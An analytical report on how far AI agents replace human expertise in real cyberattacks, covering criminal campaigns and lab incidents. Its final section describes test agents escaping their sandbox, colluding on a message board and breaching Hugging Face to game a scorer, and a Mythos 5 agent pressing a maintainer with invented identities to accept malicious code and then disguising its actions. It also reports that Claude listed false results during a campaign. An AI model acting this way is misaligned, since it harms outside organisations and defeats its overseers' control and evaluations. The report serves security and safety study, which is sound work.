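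If the attacker tried 20 companies, he breached 70% of them, and almost any company would have reason to worry. If he tried 1,400, he breached 1%, which would mainly show that some companies leave easily exploited flaws on the internet. We can't infer how many he tried from the number of sessions, because a single session could cover a long list of addresses and one difficult company could take dozens of sessions.

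What the 14 breaches imply about expertise depends on how often the agent succeeds. If it usually gets into the company its user names, it has replaced a skilled intruder. If it gets into 1% of them, it has replaced the patience needed to search for weak targets and enough skill to exploit those it finds.

### Ransomware from a seller with few skills

A person can also sell hacking tools instead of attacking companies. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the criminal can demand payment for the key. In ransomware-as-a-service, one criminal supplies the program and others pay to use it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) includes a case in which the ransomware for sale was AI-generated. According to its summary, people with few technical skills have used AI to develop ransomware, work that would previously have taken years of training.

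Unlike Dark Avenger, this supplier may know no more than the customers, so there may be nobody in the chain who understands the program.

This could hurt the seller's customers. It's easy to test whether a program encrypts a folder and decrypts it again, but someone who can't read the code will struggle to judge whether a victim could recover the files without paying. The encryption may also be impossible to reverse, as it often was in Hortea and Tapiador's early trials. Victims who learn that paying won't bring back their files have little reason to pay. An offer to sell ransomware is therefore good evidence that AI can help produce it, but weaker evidence that the ransomware works well.

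The same report describes a criminal who gave the agent more guidance. He used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it, potentially affecting at least 17 in a month, including hospitals and government bodies. He demanded between $75,000 and over $500,000, though Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid. He gave the agent a file of standing instructions with his preferred methods and a checklist for each new network. Anthropic says the file was only a guide and Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions. Even so, the file must have saved the agent from working out a new approach for every victim, whereas the man OALABS studied seems to have relied on the agent for much of that structure. The file also suggests that the criminal knew how such attacks usually proceed, unless he copied it from somebody else.

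### Six hundred firewalls and a patched server

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who used at least two commercial AI services. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS rates the attacker's own skills as low to medium.

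The attacker got in through login pages that the firewalls' owners had left open to the internet, protected only by weak passwords, and didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls. Criminals have tried common passwords automatically for decades, so the figure of 600 is by itself weak evidence of what AI contributed. It also counts devices rather than companies, and some organisations had several.

AI seems to have mattered more after the login. The attacker had it write programs to sort through the stolen settings and survey the networks behind the firewalls. AWS says so many custom tools would normally suggest a well-resourced development team. The programs were crude and failed in unusual situations, but they were good enough for the attacker to take complete password databases from several organisations. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which often precedes a ransomware attack.

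The attacker's own notes record repeated failures against harder targets, where the owner had patched the software, closed the necessary connection, or was running a version the flaw didn't affect. According to the notes, one victim's most important systems were well protected. AWS found that when standard approaches failed, the attacker couldn't debug the exploit or find another approach, and moved on to easier targets.

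Expertise would have helped the attacker most when a network differed from the plan. The AI wrote technically accurate commands, but the attacker struggled in these situations. In one case, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network and asked for a new plan to reach the remaining machines. The request was reasonable, but the attacker still needed to be able to recognise a bad plan.

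The failures resemble those of people with chatbots in RAND's trial. AWS's account doesn't show whether an agent would have solved the problem by running and correcting the commands itself, because it doesn't make clear how much the AI services ran without the attacker's involvement. Some of the obstacles would have stopped an agent as well. Debugging can't make an exploit work on a server whose owner has removed the flaw, though a stronger agent might find a different one.

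### What a capable developer added

VoidLink is malware for Linux computers, especially cloud servers. It lets an attacker control machines after breaking into them and has more than 30 add-on programs for tasks such as surveying a network. In its first analysis, *VoidLink the Cloud Native Malware Framework*, the security company Check Point credited the developers with strong skills in several programming languages and deep knowledge of operating systems.

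The company then found that the developer had left source code and planning documents exposed on a server. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (January 2026) concludes that one person probably directed the project and that AI wrote almost all of the code. The planning documents described more than 30 weeks of work by three teams that didn't exist. The project began in late November 2025, and by 4 December the software worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code.

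Writing 88,000 lines of working code in about a week is far more than one person could do by hand. But this doesn't show that AI made the developer thirty times faster. A model wrote the 30-week plan, so the plan is poor evidence of how long human programmers would have needed. The December version was also unfinished, since Check Point later saw new components appear.

The developer gave the agent a file that probably contained the initial design, and apparently a small existing program to build on. The agent turned these into detailed specifications, then wrote code in stages, each with tests the code had to pass. At the end of a stage, the developer could check the result, refine the specifications and return to the last working version if something had gone wrong. Check Point says this way of working leaves testing, integration and changes to the specifications to the human.

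So the developer used expertise to decide what to build and when a part was good enough, while the agent wrote most of the code. An unskilled person could ask for the same malware but would have trouble noticing design flaws. This matters more for VoidLink than for a single exploit, which either works or doesn't, because a large framework can pass all its tests and still be unreliable or easy to detect.

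Written plans can pass on some of this expertise. Check Point gave the recovered documents to the same kind of programming tool, and a model began to produce code that closely resembled VoidLink's. Check Point doesn't report rebuilding the whole framework, and its researchers are malware specialists. But the detailed documents gave the model fewer chances to make mistakes, so somebody with little skill could benefit from a skilled developer's plan much as they could from a finished tool.

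The evidence that the developer was skilled is also weaker than it looks. Check Point originally inferred from the quality of the code that a team of experts had written it, but nearly all of it turned out to be a model's work. Anthropic makes the general point in its September *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. The starting design and the developer's orderly way of working are better evidence of skill, though someone else could have supplied the design.

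A clearer example of an attacker with engineering skill of his own comes from a server that two researchers analysed for the security publication The DFIR Report. According to iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* (2026), the operator had a program called Bissa scanner, which used a publicly known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and recorded more than 900 successful exploits. Claude Code helped the operator understand and repair the system, but the scanner carried out the attacks. The researchers thought the operator had some sophistication but was not a top-tier developer. A working scanner of this kind can attack thousands of sites without asking a model what to do at each one. An attacker who leaves every step to an agent has to pay for its reasoning each time or steal somebody else's account.

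### The attackers nobody sees

Investigators learned the details of the 14 breaches, the firewall campaign, VoidLink and Bissa scanner because the people responsible left files where others could find them. Careful attackers are therefore missing from this evidence. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) argues that people who combine expertise with disciplined use of AI leave far fewer traces in open forums. If so, a count of known cases will make AI-assisted crime look more like the work of amateurs than it is.

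But an unskilled person who spends a weekend with an agent and breaches nobody may also go unnoticed, because no victim investigates and no researcher writes a report. Known cases would then exaggerate how well agents work for amateurs. AI companies can see some of these failures in their own records, but not when the attacker runs an open-weight model on his own computer.

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a substantial set of prompt logs that attackers had left on computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. In some of them, attackers used AI as a programmer and got very sophisticated malicious code. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had all levels of skill and mostly used closed models. The preference for closed models may partly reflect where Talos looked, since Claude Code, Codex and Gemini normally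 run their makers' closed models. The range of skill levels makes it less likely that the man OALABS studied was a unique case.

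## Criminal systems that attack without step-by-step orders

The attacker who breached 14 companies started each stage of his attacks himself, even if he typed only a few words. Other attackers have built systems that move from one stage to the next without waiting for a person. If nobody corrects an agent during an attack, human corrections can't explain its success. But the system's builder may have put a great deal of expertise into it beforehand, and investigators rarely find out who the builder was.

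### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it had detected two months earlier and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers built a framework around Claude Code and used it to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and they got into a small number of these.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points per campaign. People chose the targets and approved the move from surveying a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper, and the final choice of data to take. Claude did most of the rest, including looking for flaws, writing exploits and sorting the stolen data. Lawfare calls the humans' part "management-level decisions", such as accepting a risk or deciding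 which intelligence to collect first.

The percentage is presumably a judgement about effort. It can't be a simple count, because Claude made thousands of requests and half a dozen human decisions would be less than 1% of the total. It is also a poor measure of expertise, since deciding which of two networks is worth a risk may take more knowledge than running the next hundred commands.

Claude also sometimes reported false results, listing passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secret. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An agent can test a password by logging in, but it can't check whether a document is secret, so the human reviewers probably caught mistakes that the agent couldn't have.

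Some security researchers doubted the account and asked for technical evidence, such as the attackers' internet addresses, which would have let other companies check whether they were victims too. Others pointed out that the group had relied on open-source tools, which defenders should find easier to detect than custom malware. Lawfare replied that the new element was the framework, and that the campaign looked more like a research project on AI-assisted espionage than a normal intelligence operation. One would expect such a project to use open-source tools. This answers the objection about tools but not the request for evidence, since only Anthropic had the full logs.

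The campaign is therefore decent evidence that an agent can do most of the manual work of an intrusion. But it provides almost no evidence about what novices could do with one, because a state-backed group designed the framework and knew which decisions to make itself.

### Partial autonomy in early 2026

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI's capabilities and risks, stated in February 2026 that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack. Over the following months, Google found cases that came closer to one.

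In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. It let someone with a valid password get past the second login check in a popular tool for managing servers. The criminals planned to use it on many targets at once, but Google worked with the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack. Google inferred the use of AI from the script's style, which included textbook explanations and an invented severity score. The style is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw.

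The flaw was a mistake in logic. The developer had written an exception that contradicted the login check. Bouchari and colleagues' agents did badly on logic flaws, but they had to work out a website's unwritten rules from the outside, whereas here the rule and the exception were both in the code. Google thinks leading models are good at spotting such contradictions, though they still struggle with the complicated permission systems of large companies.

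Google also saw attackers give AI longer tasks. APT45, a North Korean group, sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. A suspected Chinese group ran two open-source agent frameworks against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security platform. One framework kept a lasting record of the target's systems and used it to choose its next tool. The other framework looked for flaws and checked whether they were real.

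PROMPTSPY, a type of Android malware, delegates much smaller decisions. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen, and Gemini returns the next tap or swipe towards a given goal. The first goal researchers documented was to keep the malicious app in the phone's list of recent apps. Google found no app containing PROMPTSPY in its official store.

### A credential theft in under six hours

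*Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a more ambitious case from the second quarter of 2026, investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. An attacker who was probably after money took over an organisation's cloud servers, then used a programming chatbot, a prompt and written agent instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords and keys. The campaign took less than six hours and compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other parties.

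The agents managed the search for vulnerable systems, fixed errors as they arose and changed the internet addresses they worked from, all without human help. The attack came from the victim's own servers, so it looked like legitimate traffic.

The six hours include both building and using the system. The attacker who broke into 600 firewalls earlier in the year also had AI write programs, but couldn't fix an attack when a network differed from the plan. In the later case, the agents handled at least the routine errors themselves. An attacker who scans widely can collect thousands of credentials from careless owners and skip everyone else, so the agents' success isn't evidence that they could have overcome a well-defended system.

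Accounts differ on who made the first break-in. Help Net Security reports that the attacker broke in and then deployed the agents, while ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the agents also compromised the cloud system. If the attacker broke in by hand, the six hours don't include a step that may have taken real skill.

Google also found a server that held more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. The same server held files of instructions and background knowledge for agents. Soon after the discovery, the exposed directory became a working dashboard for sorting and checking the secrets.

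Despite these cases, Google said in September that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, but it reported one such attack ten weeks later.

### A system that learns from patches

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published its findings on exploit_agent, a framework of cooperating agents. Google had found it on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the system watches popular web applications for new patches, compares the code before and after each one, looks for the flaw that the patch repairs, writes an exploit and runs it. It can use several models, including leading commercial ones and others that run locally.

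Suppose the date-reading program from the fuzzing example gets an update that rejects any month above 12. Anyone who compares the two versions can see that the old one mishandled month 13, without having to test a thousand random dates. Owners who haven't installed the update still have the flaw, which is now easier for others to find.

An n-day is a flaw that already has a patch, unlike a zero-day. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports Google's explanation of why models do well with n-days. The model can concentrate on a small set of material, such as the code before and after the patch, the release notes and other people's research, while a search for zero-days has to cover much more material. This makes exploit_agent's task easier than the one GPT-6 Astra faced in Irregular's tests on real products, where nobody told the agent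 where to look.

How much the attacker gains from speed depends on how quickly owners install updates. Suppose that half of the remaining unpatched websites install a given update every week. The share still open t days after its release is then

2^(−t/7).

| Exploit ready after | Websites still open |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | almost 100% |
| 4 days | 67% |
| 2 weeks | 25% |
| 30 days | 5% |

On these assumptions, an attacker who is ready after four days instead of two weeks finds 2.7 times as many websites still open to attack. Cutting the time from four days to one hour raises the number by only another 50%. The largest gains come from having an exploit within days rather than weeks, which an attacker with a chatbot and some patience might also manage.

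One example is an August 2026 campaign in which attackers combined two flaws in PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage their printers. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that the campaign began four days after the flaws became public and hit hundreds of organisations, according to the monitoring company GreyNoise. The attackers probably used AI to build and test the exploits and to compile the list of targets. They went from a first foothold to full administrator rights within minutes. The evidence of victims is much better than for exploit_agent, but the evidence that the system worked without a person is weaker.

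### What the exposed server proves

The server contained data stolen from victims, so the operator had broken into real systems. It also held programs for guessing passwords, surveying a network from inside and planting webshells, which are scripts that let an attacker control a web server remotely. Information about the victims suggests that the operator was mainly interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education.

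Google didn't disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, according to Matthews (2026) in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. It also didn't name the victims or the operator, and didn't explicitly connect any stolen data with an exploit that the system had written, according to NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*. The password-guessing programs could have broken into the same websites without an exploit.

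Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee goes further in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*. She says it was the first example Google had identified of an attacker using language models to automate the whole sequence and "gain unauthorised access to organisations". She may know of evidence that Google hasn't published. A log matching one generated exploit to the time of one break-in would settle whether she is right.

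Other details suggest that the system was at an early stage. A Russian comment in a configuration file described the model keys as being for an "exploit_agent pilot", so the operator may have regarded the whole system as a trial. One program removed webshells that other attackers had planted, which suggests that the operator expected to find websites that others had already broken into, and such websites are not a demanding test.

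Launching an exploit also doesn't mean that it works. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, released two patches on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits for the patched flaws appeared online. None worked, according to Help Net Security, and language models had probably written them. An automatic system can test its exploits and discard those that fail, but someone who sees only that it writes and launches exploits can't tell how many work.

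Google's overall exploit figures don't show the effect of such systems either. Google counted an average of 8 zero-day exploits a month in 2025 and 11 in 2026, with a jump to 22 in August. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged about 9.4, only slightly more than the year before. The August jump could have many causes, and the count doesn't separate exploits written by AI from those written by people. It also excludes exploits that a system develops from patches, because a patched flaw is no longer a zero-day.

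### How autonomous is fully autonomous?

Google announced its findings in a short post titled *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, which also promotes its own security products. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge in the next three to six months. Both statements can be true only if they refer to different things.

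The difference seems to be how much of an attack the word covers. exploit_agent goes from a patch to an attempted break-in without human help. Somebody still chose which applications it should watch, supplied the keys for the models and presumably decided what to do with the stolen data. The programs for moving around inside a victim's network were on the same server, but Google hasn't shown that the agents ran them unaided.

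The Safety Report's statement is therefore out of date for one stage of an attack, which used to require a specialist. It is still unclear whether the statement is out of date for an entire attack, from choosing a victim to profiting from the theft. The man OALABS studied got stuck at the profiting stage.

### Speed at the expense of stealth

Most of the attackers Google described used open-source frameworks for penetration testing rather than building their own systems. These frameworks coordinate groups of agents that survey a target, break in, gain higher privileges and move through the network, changing tactics according to how the target responds. The best known is ARTEX. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other sectors.

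Google has also seen attackers use two similar frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI. Attackers used CAIRN in intrusions against organisations that included American aerospace companies. One attacker adapted PentAGI and used it to scan organisations across Asia from late August to early October. The scans show that the attacker was interested in many targets, but not that it broke into any of them.

These frameworks mostly find and exploit simple flaws. Google says they "trade stealth for velocity", meaning they work fast but generate a lot of traffic and leave recognisable traces in their code. GPT-6 Astra had also improved least at evasion in Irregular's tests.

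Whether the trade is good depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose a careful team spends a week on one company and has a 50% chance of getting in, while a noisy system tries 2,000 companies in the same week and gets into 1% of them, or 20. If defenders learn to recognise the system and stop 90% of its successful attacks, two break-ins are left, which is four times the careful team's average of 0.5 per week. A criminal who will take money from anyone should therefore prefer the noisy system, but a spy who needs one particular company's files should prefer the team, because the system has only a 1% chance of getting in there and defenders will probably notice it.

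Shared frameworks also help defenders, as Dark Avenger's mutation engine did, because one detection rule can catch everyone who uses the same program. Google has released rules for ARTEX, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advises organisations on defending against such frameworks. Detection rules work less well against attackers who change the code or write their own, as at least one Chinese group was doing. Google expects future systems to be stealthier and more independent.

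### A limit of 100,000 actions

In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an agent with about 74 tools and permission to take up to 100,000 actions without asking for approval. A honeypot captured the agent's instructions but didn't run its tools. The capture therefore documents the agent's design well but doesn't show that the agent ever broke into anything.

There is no evidence that the agent ever came near its limit of 100,000 actions, but the limit suggests that its designer meant it to work for long periods without supervision. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 needed an average of 257 calls to the model for each exploit it completed. An agent with 100,000 actions could make nearly 400 attempts of that length before anyone had to check its work. But an agent that invents results, as Claude did in the espionage campaign, could waste thousands of actions on a password that never existed.

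Making 100,000 calls would also cost about $9,000 at GPT-5.5's average price per call in those successful runs. Google considers the cost of the best models and of computing power one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI.

Many attackers avoid the cost of AI models by stealing access to them. In several cases that Mandiant handled in 2026, criminals broke into a company's cloud account and used up its allowance for AI models. The fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, enough for eleven such runs, and reached $1 million in the worst cases. In another case, a network of hijacked computers used stolen keys to make millions of calls to language models in about 24 hours before the owner cancelled the keys.

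Criminals also resell stolen access for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. At those prices, the 100 million tokens that AISI allows on its simulated networks would cost between $10 and $2,500, compared with the $85 AISI paid for a run with Opus 4.6. Stolen access therefore isn't always cheaper, but the seller may offer models without safeguards and doesn't ask who the buyer is. TechRadar reports that one service charged five times the usual price once a prompt exceeded 100,000 tokens, which can raise the cost of running agents because their prompts grow with every command.

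### Who supplied the expertise

Google warns that these systems could let criminals with limited technical skills carry out attacks, and it says the open-source frameworks have a "low barrier to entry". Both claims are plausible, but neither is based on measurements of anyone's skill. In most of these cases, investigators know what the software did but very little about the person who started it.

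The frameworks contain a good deal of expert work. Their developers decided how to divide an attack into stages, which tools each agent should have and what to do when a step fails. Anyone who downloads a framework benefits from these decisions, much as the smaller models in Singer and colleagues' experiments benefited from Incalmo. But the developers wrote the frameworks for professional testers, so a complete beginner might still fail to install one.

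Attackers can also download expertise as text. Google found some of them experimenting with an add-on for Claude Code that draws on more than 85,000 real flaws, which a Chinese bug-reporting platform collected between 2010 and 2016. The people who reported those flaws mostly wanted to get them fixed. The add-on gives the model examples to reason from, so that it notices logic flaws it might otherwise overlook.

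For exploit_agent, part of the expertise came from the software's developers, who had already fixed the flaw and published the fix. The model still had to analyze the fix and write an exploit. If the system does this technical work reliably, the operator doesn't have to do it.

There is only weak evidence about the operator's own skill. According to NTN24, a comment in the configuration file told the person setting up the system to enter the keys for the models "here, not in the chat". A developer might have left this note for a less experienced partner, or a programming agent might have added it when writing the file for a user who kept pasting keys into the conversation. Either explanation would suggest that somebody involved had little experience, but an expert who had an agent write the file would have got the same note. The exposed server is also weak evidence of inexperience, since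 VoidLink's capable developer made the same mistake.

Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-funded state groups still have an advantage in long, targeted operations, while AI lowers the barrier for ordinary criminals. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says attackers mostly still go after known flaws that owners haven't fixed, only faster and on a larger scale. Together, these views suggest that the systems replace expertise in the attacks that need the least of it, such as breaking into a website through a known flaw before the owner updates it.

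This also makes an unskilled operator hard to recognise from the results. An unattended system can give up on hard targets thousands of times, at little cost if someone else pays for the model, and the data it does steal will look much like what an expert would have stolen. The difference would show up in the organisations it failed to enter, but those rarely appear on a captured server.

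## Laboratory agents that attacked real systems during tests

In two incidents in July 2026, agents attacked real organisations although nobody had asked them to. Staff at OpenAI and AISI had given them security exercises, and the agents looked outside the exercises for a way to pass. Whoever ran exploit_agent intended to break into websites, but in these incidents no human attacker chose the victims, planned the attacks or corrected mistakes. The incidents are therefore the strictest test so far of what agents can do without human direction.

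### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI used ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, to measure its models' hacking ability with the usual filters off. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and supposedly no contact with the others. Some got out of their test environment onto the internet, and then into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

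METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model is about as large as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

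The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Unlike AISI's ranges, Hugging Face's network had no planted flaws or prepared route. But the agents had some luck, because a few users had left working login keys exposed on the internet.

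Most of the agents on the message board were stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board.

### An attack based on a mistake

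Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting that flag. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended flaw, and they expected to fail it. They spent days trying to fool this second check, which OpenAI wasn't running.

METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because it might hold records of other test runs, which they hoped would reveal how the scoring worked. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal the solutions. METR's data are consistent with both explanations. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%, but a language model made these classifications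 and METR didn't check them in detail.

Neither account suggests that the agents wanted to do damage. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The mistake lasted so long because the agents had no way to check for it. They could test an exploit as often as they liked, but each agent could submit only one answer, which ended its run. A human in the same position could have asked the organisers how the scoring worked.

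### How the agents divided the work

The board began when an agent with an impossible task asked whether anyone had an idea. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. The first agent handed over the research and sent a file of notes listing what it had already examined, so the new agent didn't have to repeat that work.

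The newcomer became the main coordinator. It sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face, where participants specialised in particular parts of the network.

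Agents also developed rules for sharing files and machines. Each shared file could have an owner, and other agents could object to a change or ask for a delay. In one team, an important file disappeared and its owner didn't reply. Another agent tested its own copy, looked up how long the team had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it.

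The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, then went ahead when none did. Agents sometimes duplicated work or overwrote each other's files, and one accidentally posted under another's name. After that, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove who had written a message, though at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

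Agents learned to leave notes for other agents partly through training. OpenAI found that they had been doing so since May, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. On 6 July, OpenAI erased an earlier message board while dealing with an outage the agents had caused. Agents built another within about 20 hours of the first new runs.

### What sharing results is worth

On 10 July, one agent found the login keys and posted them. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. A second agent reproduced this and posted instructions, and the share of active agents taking part in the attack soon rose from about 20% to more than 90%. That afternoon, a third agent ran code on a server, and the others built on its work.

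A simple calculation shows why this helps so much. Suppose that an attack needs three discoveries in a row, and that each agent has a 1% chance of making any one of them. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one completes the attack is about 0.07%:

1 − (1 − 0.01³)^700 ≈ 0.0007.

If they share each discovery, only one agent has to succeed at each step, and the chance rises to about 99.7%:

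(1 − 0.99^700)³ ≈ 0.997.

The real benefit must be smaller, because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same places, but even a much smaller benefit would be large. Sharing also lets a weaker agent use a stronger agent's discoveries. One agent running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced an exploit already used in the attack and ran code on a different Hugging Face server.

### Recovering from failure

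The agents' computers sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state, which erased recent work and the agent's memory of it. The agents seem to have responded by storing copies of their notes on the board. They also tried to find out what caused the crashes, so that they could use crashes to replace their tasks with easier ones. One agent volunteered to trigger a crash and never came back. The others warned against repeating the test.

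The agents first suspected that the machines had run out of memory, but they dropped this theory when agents with plenty of memory also reported crashes. Other agents then confidently but wrongly predicted when the next crashes would come. Finally, one agent set up an automatic log of each crash.

An agent can't learn from an experiment that ends its own run, but other agents in its group can. Some agents recruited others to try risky experiments, pressing those that had little budget left or thought they had already spoiled their score. Several agents lost their chance of passing by doing this, and the rest got the results. Retrying normally helps little when one failure ends the attempt, but a group of hundreds that shares its notes loses only one member to such a failure, unless it also alerts a defender.

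The group succeeded only at the break-in, although OpenAI reported that it "successfully completed its objectives". METR saw no evidence that the agents had found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, and can't tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

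METR's account of the coordination also calls for some caution. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 logs, most of them extremely long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. METR warns that the model made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and well organised the agents were. The message counts are more reliable than the stories about individual agents.

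### AISI's incident

Two weeks later, AISI had a similar problem. It was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one and had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape from anything. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

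Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included such an action, compared with 1 of the 35 with Sol (3%). These aren't reliable rates for the two models, because most of the activity came from one agent's sustained effort and the runs influenced each other. That agent left public messages offering to work with others, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. Mythos 5 hadn't gone through OpenAI's training, so reusing another agent's work isn't unique to OpenAI's models.

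In the most serious case, the agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which puts malicious code into software that other people install. It proposed a change to an open-source project, then used invented identities to press a maintainer (someone who looks after the project) to accept it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent tried to make its earlier activity look harmless.

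AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being careful. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert.

The maintainer's refusal shows a limit of feedback. An agent can test whether code runs, but it can't test in private whether a stranger will trust it, and each attempt to persuade that person gives them more evidence that something is wrong.

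### Why the agents left their task

In its first account of the causes, published in August, AISI says that the agents pursued a difficult goal persistently, had open internet access, and had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. This situation resembles the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, but the error can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

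AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and to what extent it thought they were part of the exercise. In October, AISI published a separate analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the supply-chain attack and draws wider lessons about oversight.

AISI also ran simulations to study the behaviour safely. It reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

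This doesn't show that Astra is better at such attacks, because the rate also depends on how often a model chooses to try them. A less able model that tried often could have a higher rate than an able one that rarely did. How often each model succeeded once it had started would be more useful for judging whether agents can replace expertise.

### What a novice would have lacked

The Hugging Face intrusion is strong evidence that agents can carry out a long attack on a real company without an expert directing them. The agents found a way in, decided what to do next and recovered from many of their own failures. They still drew on expertise from their training and from the specialists who had set up the tasks and tools.

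A novice couldn't easily have repeated the attack. OpenAI never sold access to the main model and has since restricted access to it. Hundreds of agents worked for days, some with reasoning budgets far larger than those in OpenAI's public products. METR used about $400,000 worth of free model access just to analyse the logs. The agents also started with hacking exercises, which gave them a reason to look for flaws before anyone mentioned Hugging Face.

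Safeguards would have been another obstacle. OpenAI says that its production filters would have flagged the dangerous activity. It also found that agents attacked infrastructure outside their task less than a hundredth as often when they had the instructions and software that ordinary Codex users get. That second result is reassuring about accidents, but it is weak evidence about crime because it covers only attacks that nobody requested, and a criminal would request them.

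A user without expert knowledge would also need the agents to attack the target he chose. OpenAI's agents were told to exploit a particular flaw, but broke into Hugging Face instead to look for information they didn't need. Someone who couldn't follow their work might pay for several days of activity and get nothing he could use. The agents were also easy to notice. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.
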